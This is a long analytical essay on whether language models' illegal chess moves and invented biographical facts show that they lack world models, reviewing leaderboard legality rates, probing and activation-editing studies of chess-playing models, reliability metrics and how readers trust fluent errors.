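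The scores could describe the same quality of play as those in *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, though they look much worse. There, 99.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's first attempts at medium reasoning effort were legal. With 40 moves per game and each error in a different game, as in the first example, that rate gives a coherence of 0.80, close to the 0.810 that ChessBench reports. Readers would conclude from one leaderboard that the model almost never breaks the rules, and from the other that it does so in a substantial share of its games.

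The two leaderboards also give this model very different ratings, 1149 on ChessBench and 2037 on the Lichess scale. Elo ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, so the gap doesn't measure anything by itself. Claude's summary calls the best language models novices based on the lower figure, but the same model ranks well above Maia-1100 on the Lichess scale.

### Results from late 2026

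*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* has the most complete recent figures on legality. In mid-November 2026 it covered more than 130 combinations of model and reasoning setting. A model that makes an illegal move is told so and may try once more, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. The legal-move column counts only first attempts, so the retry doesn't inflate it. On the rating scale, Maia-1100 is fixed at 1628 and a random player at 400.

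| Model and reasoning setting | Games | Legal first attempts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 13 | 99.8% | 2243 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | 36 | 99.8% | 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 61 | 99.5% | 1996 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 4 | 98.7% | 1783 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 118 | 99.6% | 1643 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 62 | 99.7% | 1072 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 55 | 96.8% | 501 |
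| GPT-4 | 204 | 86.9% | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 299 | 47.8% | −500 |

GPT-6 Astra made about one illegal first attempt in 200 moves, and the Gemini 4 models about one in 500. Astra and both Gemini 4 models rank clearly above Maia-1100, which no model had beaten in the games Liu and colleagues ran. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from four games. If each had about 40 moves, the model made roughly two illegal attempts, so its true rate could be as good as Astra's or several times worse.

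A model that attempts fewer illegal moves isn't always a stronger player. GPT-5.2 attempted slightly fewer than Astra, but its rating was more than 900 points lower. GPT-4 rated below the random player, whose moves are always legal. It won 96 games but probably lost many others by forfeit.

The old gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct still makes legal moves more often than many newer chat models. On the leaderboard, 99.6% of its moves were legal. In Acher's games against Stockfish, the rate was about 99.7%, counting all 70 unusable outputs as illegal. The two rates may be close partly by luck, since the prompts differed. The figure of one illegal move in 3,800 from Acher's games leaves out outputs that weren't complete moves.

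Models usually attempted illegal moves less often when they wrote out their reasoning. Without reasoning, 91.2% of GPT-5's first attempts over 54 games were legal. At medium reasoning effort, it made no illegal attempts in 22 games. Reasoning raised the share of legal first attempts from 90.1% to 96.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 97.5% to 99.7% for GPT-5.2. The amount of reasoning can matter too. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview's effort was raised from medium to high, its share of legal first attempts rose from 95.2% to 99.7% and its chess rating rose from 623 to 1963.

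GPT-5.5 is an exception. Its rate fell slightly with each increase in reasoning effort, from 98.0% at the low setting to 96.8% at the highest. The differences are small and may be chance, but extra reasoning evidently didn't help. GPT-5.5 also did worse than the older GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did with reasoning, so a newer model isn't always more reliable.

All these rates depend on the model receiving the correct position, as a FEN, on every turn. If it loses track of a piece, the next FEN gives the piece's location, but a model given only a move list doesn't get this help. Test conditions can have a large effect on the results. Acher, who was looking for a failure, needed only four moves to make GPT-5 play an illegal one, yet GPT-5 played 22 games on the leaderboard without an illegal move.

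## Whether illegal moves show that a model has no picture of the board

A model that moves a pinned pawn may have lost track of the queen pinning it, or it may have the queen on the right square but fail to work out that the pawn can't move. The illegal move is the same in both cases. Marcus nevertheless concludes from such moves that language models have no adequate picture of the board. Experiments on the inner workings of small chess-playing models can now test part of that claim.

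### Marcus's argument

Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of things in some part of the world. He allows them to be incomplete and somewhat inaccurate, but they must be stable enough to trust. In chess, a world model is a record of which piece stands on each square, which the player updates after every move and consults before the next one. Ordinary chess programs keep such a record, as did the program Alan Turing designed in the 1940s.

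His argument about chess has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models make illegal moves, although they can state the rules and their training data probably includes millions of games.
2. A system with a proper model of the board and the rules would not make such moves.
3. Language models therefore have no proper model of the board and the rules.

The illegal moves are well documented, though they have become much rarer in the best models of late 2026. The argument's weak point is the claim that a system with a proper model of the board would not make them. This claim is false if "proper" means a correct record of the pieces, since Inarkiev could see the whole board at the World Blitz Championship and still left his king in check. If "proper" means always applying every rule correctly, the claim is true by definition, but the conclusion then means little more than that language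 models sometimes break the rules.

Marcus also argues, without relying on illegal moves, that nobody can point to a database inside a language model, or to the place where it stores everything about one person. Developers don't build such a database into the models, and they don't program in a chessboard either. But training might still produce an unlabelled record of the board, spread over many internal numbers, and the model might use that record much as a chess program uses its board.

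### Weaker senses of "world model"

Researchers often use "world model" for something less than Marcus requires. In the weakest sense, a model has a world model if a probe can read information about the world from its internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train without changing the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that recovered the coordinates of cities and landmarks from Llama-2, a general-purpose model. Such information may have no effect on what the model writes.

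A stronger sense requires the model to use the information, so that changing it changes the output in the expected way. An even stronger sense requires consistency. For example, the model should treat two move lists alike if they lead to the same position.

Marcus also mentions another definition, from a Google DeepMind paper, of a world model as a function that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. He doubts that such functions are enough for general intelligence, but he concedes that if "state" is read broadly enough, perhaps any sort of model would count. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "world model" means.

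Marcus also discusses research by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who argue that language models can represent simple facts faithfully inside and still fail to express them that way. Marcus suspects that the representation also fails when the facts are more complex. But if Feng and colleagues are right about simple facts, a wrong output doesn't prove that the model lacks the right information.

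### Four explanations for the same mistake

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out that conventional chess software stores the board and the rules explicitly, which largely guarantees a consistent position. A language model has no such guarantee, so researchers need experiments to find out whether it keeps track of the pieces. An illegal move alone leaves at least four possibilities open. The table applies them to the pinned pawn on e6, which stands between Black's queen on e7 and White's king on e1.

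| Explanation | The pinned pawn | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no record of the position | It has lost the queen on e7 | It can't say where the pieces are, and probes can't find them |
| It has a record but draws the wrong conclusion | It has the queen on e7 but misses the pin | It reconstructs the position correctly but lists illegal moves |
| It has a record but doesn't use it | The queen's square has no effect on its choice | A probe finds the queen, but changing that information doesn't change the move |
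| It has a record only in familiar positions | It would avoid the mistake in a common opening | It does well after normal moves and badly after random ones |

To tell these apart, an experimenter could give one model the moves of a game and ask it for the position, the legal moves and a move of its own. Giving the model the FEN in a second round would show how many errors came from losing track of the pieces. The experimenter would then repeat everything with random games and, if the model's internal activity is accessible, alter its internal record of a single piece. Published studies each do part of this, mostly on different models.

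### Locating a piece and moving it legally

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues used a model's move predictions to test whether it tracks where the pieces are, without examining its internals. They trained small models from scratch on up to 200,000 games, writing each move as a starting square and an ending square. When a prompt ends with "f1", the model has to supply a square that the piece on f1 can move to. In one version, they also inserted the moving piece's letter into some of the training moves, so that at test time they could write "N" and check whether the model named a square with a knight on it.

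The test had 1,000 positions, each after 51 to 100 plies of a game that was not in the training data. Given the type of piece that moved next in the real game, the version trained on 200,000 games always named a square with a suitable piece. Given another type that could legally move, it did so 99.6% of the time. It was less reliable at choosing legal ending squares, with 97.0% accuracy when given the starting square from the real game and 93.1% when given the square of a different piece that could move.

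Among the errors with these other pieces, the researchers counted three in which the model moved a piece in a way that its type never moves, 29 in which another piece was in the way, and 36 in which the move left the player's own king in check. So the model usually had the right type of piece on the starting square but failed to account for the rest of the board.

More training data also reduced some kinds of error more than others. In the version without inserted letters, going from 15,000 to 200,000 games cut moves of the wrong type from 173 to 4 per 1,000. Blocked moves fell from 90 to 26, and moves that left the king in check fell only from 80 to 49. Most of the remaining 49 were king moves onto attacked squares.

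These results are good evidence against concluding from an illegal move that a model has no picture of the board, but they don't fully distinguish between the possible explanations for such moves. A move through another piece may mean that the model didn't check the path, or that it had lost track of the piece in the way. The location test required only one correct square at a time, not the whole position. Toshniwal and colleagues also suggest that the models may imitate how players avoid check instead of learning a general procedure for avoiding it, which is close to Marcus's view.

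### Reading and changing the board

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board in which each move flips some of the opponent's discs to the player's own colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues published a study of Othello-GPT, a model they had trained on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

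Linear probes, which can only add up weighted internal values, made many errors. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), small neural networks used as probes reduced the error rate to 1.7%. But *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that, because the moves determine the board, a capable enough probe might find traces of the moves in the model and work out the board itself.

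Later work by Neel Nanda and colleagues largely answered it. Linear probes succeeded when the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black and white. Both teams also altered the model's internal board, for example by turning over one disc, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The model was therefore using the board information to predict moves.

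Marcus treats Othello-GPT as a possible exception. He calls it the only solid result he has seen for a system that reliably keeps and uses a full model of even modest complexity, though he still calls its world model "alleged". As far as he knew in June 2025, nobody had systematically shown the same for a more complicated game.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, had already reported such a result for chess. He trained two small models only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human games from Lichess. The smaller model's moves were legal 99.6% of the time and the larger model's 99.8%. The larger model scored 64% against Stockfish at its lowest level, roughly 1300 Elo. All 100 games in a random sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't replaying memorised games.

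Karvonen's linear probes assigned each square one of 13 labels: empty, or one of the six types of piece in either colour. On 10,000 new games, the best probe of the larger model labelled 99.6% of squares correctly. Probes of an untrained network with the same design reached 75%, so high scores should be judged against that baseline. An accuracy of 99.6% still means about one wrong square in every four positions on average.

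He then changed the models' internal representation of the board in 5,000 positions. In each, he found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the pattern that represented that piece on that square, leaving the text of the game unchanged. After this deletion, 92% of the larger model's moves were legal on a board without the piece. Without the deletion, about 41% were, mainly because the model often moved the missing piece.

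The deletion did more than discourage moves from one square. Other pieces began to move onto the square where the deleted piece still stood in the real game, and as a result the share of moves that were legal on the real board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%. One would expect these errors if the model was using its altered picture of the board to choose moves. However, the method was imprecise. In one example, deleting a pawn also made the model's record of the other pawns less distinct.

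Karvonen's models therefore had much of what Marcus describes. Nobody had programmed them to track the pieces, but they kept a record that changed during the game and influenced their moves. It is less clear whether the record was stable enough, because probes and legal-move rates on ordinary games can make a model look more consistent than it is.

### Valid moves from an incoherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show the problem with counting valid moves. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions.

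A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, out of 4,096 possible pairs of starting and ending squares. A legal-move rate of 99.8% is therefore much better evidence of board tracking in chess than in the disc game, where a random move is far more likely to be legal. But the rate can still miss differences that matter only later in the game.

Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that look further ahead. The first checks whether a model allows the same continuations after different histories that lead to the same state. In chess, for example, "1. Nf3 Nf6 2. Nc3" and "1. Nc3 Nf6 2. Nf3" reach the same position. The second checks whether the model correctly distinguishes the continuations allowed after histories that lead to different states.

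Castling shows why the second test needs several moves. After "1. Nf3 Nf6", White may later castle on the king's side. If both players then move a rook to the neighbouring square and back, the pieces stand where they stood before, but White has lost that right. White's next legal moves are the same in both cases because the bishop on f1 still blocks castling, so a test of one move would miss the difference. It appears only once the bishop has moved away.

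Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to models they had trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns the models proposed were possible, and the models usually found the shortest route. Their internal activity also seemed to encode the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' answers, it contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. The models' routes also broke down when the researchers introduced detours, whereas a good human driver can get around a closed street despite mistakes in their own mental map.

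The researchers report similar incoherence in models trained on Othello. Their results support Marcus's conclusion better than illegal moves do, because their tests examine the map directly and reveal faults even in models whose next moves are almost always valid.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for the same kind of weakness in chess. They trained 24 models, using different collections of games and different training methods. The models trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on test games. The researchers then tested the models against opponents that played legal moves chosen to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. For most of the models, at least one of these opponents provoked an illegal move in almost every game.

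A model trained in the ordinary way on 16 million Lichess games did better, making an illegal move in just under two fifths of its games against the strongest attack. But those games began with ten moves from its training data, and when they began with 60 random plies instead, the attack succeeded in 86% of games. Against an opponent that moved at random, the same change raised the failure rate from 11% to 50%. Many of the models also suddenly became very unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. A record of the current position alone would not explain this drop.

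Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, tested unfamiliar positions more directly. They trained models on ten million human games to state the complete position after each move, including castling rights and move counters, rather than to choose moves. An answer counted as correct only if every detail was right. The largest models, of four different designs, got at least 99.95% of positions right in new human games and between 96.6% and 99.0% in random games of the same length. One design that scored 98.7% on those random games fell to 61% on full-length ones.

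So even models trained explicitly to track the board rely partly on how people usually play. They can also track it in unfamiliar positions, though, since they were still right most of the time in games unlike any a person would play.

### Whether the models use the board they have

Balogh and Jelasity also used probes, but their conclusion seems to contradict Karvonen's. They found that in most of their models, the board a probe could read from the model's activity had little or no causal role in choosing the next move. Training a model to report the board alongside its moves hardly reduced its illegal moves. In another attack, the opponent tried to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. When the Lichess model replied with an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the probe's board in 81% of cases.

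This is the clearest case of a model making illegal moves despite having usable information about the position. It counts against inferring from illegal moves that a model has no picture of the board. It also counts against crediting the model with a world model in Marcus's sense, because a record of the position is of little use if it doesn't guide the moves.

The contradiction with Karvonen may arise because the researchers examined different layers. A model processes text in a series of layers, and Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last one. When Karvonen edited a single layer of his eight-layer model, editing the fifth worked best, and 85.5% of the resulting moves were legal on the altered board. Editing the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than no edit. The model may have used the board in its middle layers and largely determined its move by the last. If so, the weak relationship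 found in the last layer doesn't show that the board was unused earlier.

### From small chess models to chatbots

The small models disprove the general claim in Marcus's essay that systems of this kind never form a proper model of anything, if "proper" allows for some errors. Learning to predict the next piece of text can produce a record of the board that influences the moves, but this doesn't mean that ChatGPT has one. Karvonen's models were trained only on 16 million games. A general model's training text includes chess in several notations among texts on many other subjects, and the model is then trained further to hold conversations. Likewise, a weakness in a model with 86 million parameters, the size that Balogh and Jelasity used, need not persist in a much larger one.

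The companies behind the leading chatbots don't let outside researchers read the models' internal activity, so these researchers mostly have to judge the models by their output. An early test in *ChessGPT* (2023) had models convert move lists to FEN, a text notation for board positions. Two general models used as baselines scored below 10% for similarity to the right answer, while models the researchers had trained on chess did well.

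Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the same task with 10,000 Lichess games, cut off after 5 to 50 moves. They argue that counting wrong squares is misleading, since a board missing a king has only one error but makes no sense as a position. Instead, they take random sequences of four plies that are legal on the model's board and measure what fraction are also legal on the real one. The average fraction fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. If each ply had the same chance of being legal, that chance would have fallen from 88% to 35%.

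GPT-4o's written answers about the position clearly became less accurate as games went on. Harang and colleagues caution that a wrong answer here doesn't prove the model failed to track the board, because it may have had trouble with the format, and different instructions can change the result considerably. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the model did track the board. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

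Published tests come close to separating the explanations for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues asked R1 and another Chinese reasoning model to reconstruct the board in blindfold games, which supply only the moves, and both did so with low accuracy. But R1 answered almost perfectly when given a position and asked for the legal moves of a piece. Its main difficulty in blindfold games was evidently keeping track of the pieces, not applying the rules. Marcus's diagnosis therefore looks right about the board but wrong about the rules, at least for R1 in 2025.

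The same researchers found that models without extended reasoning made almost no real attempt to reconstruct the board in these games. Reasoning models did try, but only o3 managed it satisfactorily.

Newer models are better at updating the board over short sequences of moves. *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, reports that GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97% on the category of Wen and colleagues' test that covers the rules and the board, including updates of up to 15 plies. This is much shorter than a whole game, but no model could score so highly by only repeating familiar openings.

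Lichess also summarises a 2026 study by Pleiss and colleagues on unfamiliar positions. They tested OpenAI models on common openings, on positions ten random moves away from these, and on boards with up to ten randomly placed pieces on each side. On the random boards, only about a quarter of ChatGPT's moves were legal when it didn't use extended reasoning. A random arrangement has no game leading up to it, so the models must have received the position itself, and losing track of earlier moves can't explain these errors.

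With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made almost no illegal moves, though its moves on the random boards were still poor. It could evidently work out which moves were legal, but only by writing out intermediate steps. This suggests that the illegal moves a model makes when it has to answer at once are better evidence of what it can do in a single step than of what it can do with more time.

Written reasoning also complicates Marcus's definition. A model that writes down the position after every move has a record it can update and consult, but the record is in the text, not inside the model. If the record is correct, it is hard to see why its location should matter for playing legally, since people also use boards and score sheets.

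### The odd case of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

Results from OpenAI's 2023 models suggest that illegal moves don't reliably measure how good a model's picture of the board is. In Acher's games, the weaker gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played legal moves far more consistently than GPT-4, while gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model closest to it in name, failed in almost every game. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for these differences: the amount of chess in the training data, the effect of training a model for chat, and the form of the prompt.

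The blogger Dynomight tested these ideas in two posts in November 2024. In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played very well against Stockfish set to a low level, while all the other models, including GPT-4o, played terribly. In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Dynomight asked GPT-4o to write out the whole game so far before adding its move, and it played much better. Giving it a few examples of good replies also helped. These experiments measured how well the models played, not how often they attempted illegal moves.

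Repeating the game puts a chat model in the middle of a move list, the kind of text from which it probably learned most of its chess. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is in that situation from the start, because it just continues the text. Dynomight's explanation is that OpenAI's base models learned from many good games, and that chat training makes this ability harder to reach without the right prompt. In support, Dynomight cites an OpenAI paper according to which GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. Chess data alone can't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, unless the older model was trained on even more of it.

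Other experiments also suggest that the form of the prompt matters. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), models trained further on chess did much better with standard notation, such as "Nf3", than with pairs of squares, such as "g1f3", probably because standard notation is more common in training data. They did about as well with a FEN as with a move list. Standard notation and pairs of squares describe the same moves, so a player who worked entirely from a picture of the board would only need to translate between them.

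A prompt can also suggest how well the players play. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, his larger model's score against Stockfish fell from 70% to 17%. A probe he had trained to distinguish strong players from weak ones classed 99.4% of such games as weak. When he strengthened the model's internal pattern for strong players, its score rose to 43%. The model had apparently been predicting weak players' moves rather than playing as well as it could. Acher's prompt, which presented the game as one between grandmasters, may have had the opposite effect. Imitation of weak players explains bad moves better than illegal ones, though, since even weak players' games on Lichess contain no illegal moves.

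The important point for Marcus's argument is that a missing ability can't explain all of GPT-4o's earlier failures, since it played much better after a change of prompt that told it nothing new about the game. But the good play of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct doesn't prove that it has a coherent picture of the board, since the taxi models found valid routes with an impossible map. Its few illegal moves offer a clue, because in seven of the eight that Acher examined, the piece could have moved that way if other pieces had stood elsewhere. Toshniwal and colleagues' best model mostly failed in the same way, although it could locate individual pieces almost perfectly. OpenAI could use Karvonen's method to look for a representation of the board inside gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but outsiders can't, because the company has never released the model itself.

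## What the two failures show about reliability

Outsiders can count how often gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct makes illegal moves, though they can't search its internals for a representation of the board. The count is evidence of its reliability, meaning how consistently a system does a task correctly across different cases and repeated attempts.

### Reliability, accuracy and capability

A system is capable of a task if it can do it at all. Suppose a model gives a person's correct birthday on 90% of independent attempts. In five attempts it is almost certain to be right at least once, but the chance that it is right all five times is only 59%. One success is enough for a demonstration, but a website that generates a new biography for every visitor needs the model to be right each time.

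Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model's errors are consistent. Two models could both score 90% on 1,000 birthdays, one by always getting the same 900 people right and the other by getting each person right nine times out of ten. Users of the first model might learn whom it gets wrong, perhaps people with few web pages about them. Users of the second can't predict its errors, although they could expose many of them by asking twice.

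Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, have a measure that separates the two models. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then:

`consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks`

The model that always gets the same people right scores 1, and the other scores 0.64. A model that got every birthday wrong every time would also score 1, so the measure should be reported with accuracy.

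The scheme, taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, divides reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness means results hold up when someone rewords the request or a tool fails. Predictability means the system's confidence indicates which answers are right, and safety means failures do limited damage. Calibration is part of predictability but isn't enough by itself, since a well-calibrated model can still often be wrong. Fluency isn't part of the scheme because it describes only how an answer reads.

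Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and each attempted every task five times. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but reliability improved only moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on web research. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The customer-service set had only 26 tasks, and the results might have differed with other software around the models. Still, the study is good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically make models more reliable in other ways.

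### How small error rates add up

A chess game or a biography has many places to go wrong. If each step has a probability p of being right, independently of the others, then for n steps:

`chance of no error = pⁿ`

A model whose moves are legal 99% of the time will complete 40 moves without an illegal one in about 67% of games. To do so in 95% of games, it needs a legal-move rate of about 99.87%, or one illegal move in roughly 780. For a biography with 30 facts, each with a 97% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is about 40%.

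*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue, more optimistically, that once a model is right most of the time, a small gain in accuracy per step greatly lengthens the tasks it can finish. The last column of the table gives the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to one half, `ln(0.5) / ln(p)`.

| Correct per step | 30 facts, no error | 40 moves, no error | Steps to a 50% chance |
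|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 40% | 30% | 23 |
| 99% | 74% | 67% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 86% | 82% | 138 |
| 99.87% | 96% | 95% | 533 |

On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's first attempts and 99.8% of Gemini 4 Argon's were legal. This small difference grows over a game. At these rates, GPT-6 Astra would play 40 moves without an illegal first attempt about 82% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon about 92%.

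All these figures assume that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. Real errors tend to cluster, which usually leaves more games or biographies without errors. If 99% of moves were legal and the illegal ones came in groups of four, about 90% of 40-move games would have no illegal moves, instead of 67%.

For biographies, the average can also hide large differences in accuracy between people. Suppose half are famous, with 99.5% of facts correct, and half are obscure, with 94.5% correct. The average is still 97%, but about 52% of the biographies will be free of errors, not 40%. The rate is 86% for the famous half and only 18% for the obscure half, so someone asking about an obscure local official is much less likely to get an error-free biography than the overall rate suggests.

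Errors cluster partly because one mistake can cause more. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without written reasoning, had made an error in more than half its runs. When the researchers put wrong totals into the earlier conversation, the models made more errors on later steps. Wrong totals didn't have this effect on reasoning models, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single reply.

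In a chess game played from a move list, one mistake about the board may similarly lead to several illegal moves. Only the first makes a clean game faulty, so applying the simple formula to the average rate would predict too few clean games. But accuracy fell in long conversations even when all the earlier totals were correct, so a rate measured in short games may underestimate errors in long ones.

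An average can't show which of these patterns produced it. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. In 2026 he concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, could also produce the data behind this conclusion.

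Running the same task several times gives better information. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Much of the failure therefore depended on which task the agent was given. Repeating the same chess positions and biographies would show whether the same is true of illegal moves and invented facts.

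### Why readers miss fluent errors

Good prose used to take education and effort, so readers had some reason to treat it as a sign of competence. Language models produce it easily, whether or not the content is true. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 81 people judge true and fabricated summaries. Without any other information, participants gave the fabrications an average of 6.28 and the true texts 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. They showed no sign of being able to tell the two apart, though a study of this size could miss a modest ability to do so.

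A display of how much evidence supported each text made a large difference. With it, true summaries scored 4.15 points higher than fabricated ones. However, the researchers made sure the display was always correct, which real software can't guarantee.

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but apparently only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered science and logic questions, discussed some of them with an AI model, and then answered again. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right model, though the researchers don't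 treat that difference as real.

The wrong model was following instructions to argue for false answers, and the questions were hard for people, so the 48% does not estimate how often people believe ordinary chatbot errors. The effect of feedback is more relevant here because the two tasks differ in how much feedback users get. Chess software rejects an illegal move at once, so the player sees the failure. Nothing alerts the reader when a biography gives the wrong birthplace, so a reader could use the same chatbot for months without learning to doubt it.

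The wording of an answer also affects how much people trust it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the accuracy of answers better when the explanations expressed doubt in line with the model's internal probabilities. The models tested are old, but the finding is about readers, so it probably still applies. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports a larger experiment, with 1,364 participants, in which seeing a model's answers and stated confidence appeared to make people more confident in their own answers.

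*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) calculates the risk by multiplying how often a model sounds sure when it is wrong by how often people rely on wording that sounds sure. Developers can directly reduce only the first. Even a properly hedged statement may lose its qualifications as it is repeated. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers found scientific texts more credible after AI models had repeatedly passed them to one another, including texts that began with careful qualifications. The effect on readers' decisions was less clear. A biography that says someone "may have been born in 1961" could lose the "may" in the same way when another chatbot summarises it.

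### Whether both failures have one cause

Marcus attributes both invented facts and illegal moves to large language models' lack of a world model. He links hallucination to this lack again in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, which reports his view that such problems are inherent in the technology.

Both kinds of error come from a program that produces likely text without a built-in check. The same program also produces correct birthplaces and legal moves, so this shared cause doesn't explain why a model fails in one case and succeeds in another. A useful explanation has to predict when errors become more or less common.

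| Explanation | Prediction for biographies | Prediction for chess |
|---|---|---|
| Missing state: no stable record to consult | Mix-ups even about famous people | More illegal moves from a move list than from a given position |
| Missing knowledge | More errors about obscure people, fewer with search | Few illegal moves, since the rules are widely published |
| Reward for guessing | Fewer false answers when errors cost points | Little effect, since a player has to move |
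| Weak self-checking | Fewer false claims after a second look | Fewer illegal moves with written reasoning |

The evidence that errors come from missing knowledge is strongest for biographies. In 2023 ChatGPT was much less accurate about obscure people than about famous ones, and access to search later removed most of o3's errors. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for illegal chess moves, because models that can recite the rules still break them.

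The missing-state explanation works better for chess. DeepSeek-R1 could list a piece's legal moves when it was given the position, but it often couldn't work out the position from the moves. The same problem appears outside chess. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), researchers inserted other text while models kept a written counter, and this harmed the counter's accuracy far more than the models' work on individual steps. There is less evidence for biographies. Google's summary of Harry Shearer's life looks like a case of missing state, but a single summary can't test the explanation. Researchers could test it by asking models about many well-documented people, phrasing the questions about each person in several ways, and checking whether the answers agree.

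The reward for guessing has a clear effect on short factual questions, where GPT-5-mini answered almost everything once the prompt told it to guess. This explanation is harder to apply to chess. In *LLM CHESS*, models could ask for the legal moves before playing, so a habit of answering without checking might explain some errors, but it can't easily explain why some models chose an illegal move when they had the full list.

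Weak self-checking, like missing state, would lead to errors in both tasks, but the evidence is mixed. Written reasoning usually reduced illegal moves but didn't reliably prevent false claims in biographies. On short factual questions, comparing two answers sharply reduced GPT-5's wrong answers. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside feedback. In one comparison it describes, a model with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while one with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because its remaining errors were harder.

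These results make sense if a check needs something to check against. A chess position provides that, but a half-remembered birthday doesn't.

If one defect caused both failures, models that did better on one task should generally do better on the other. But OpenAI's o3, the only model to reconstruct the board satisfactorily in Liu and colleagues' blindfold games, made false claims in biographies at about four times the rate of GPT-4o. This doesn't refute Marcus, since o3's results could reflect something unusual in its training. It does make a single cause less likely than several, with missing knowledge mattering most in biographies of obscure people and missing board state mattering most in long games.

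### From chess and biographies to other tasks

Even if the causes differ, failures on simple tasks might be a warning about harder ones. Marcus argues this in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. When researchers at Apple tested Claude, it solved the puzzle with seven discs less than 80% of the time and almost never with eight. Giving a model the solution method didn't help. Marcus concludes that nobody can expect such a model to solve complex problems reliably, and he warns that success on easy versions can mislead people into thinking the model has a general solution.

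Compounding doesn't fully explain the Hanoi result. The puzzle takes at least 127 moves with seven discs and at least 255 with eight. A model that solved seven discs 80% of the time, with independent errors at a constant rate, should solve eight about 64% of the time. Another cause must have contributed, such as an error rate that rose with length or a limit on how much the model could write. Sinha and colleagues think the models in this test had the right plan but failed to carry it out. If so, the result is good evidence against trusting long unchecked outputs, but weaker evidence that the models can't reason.

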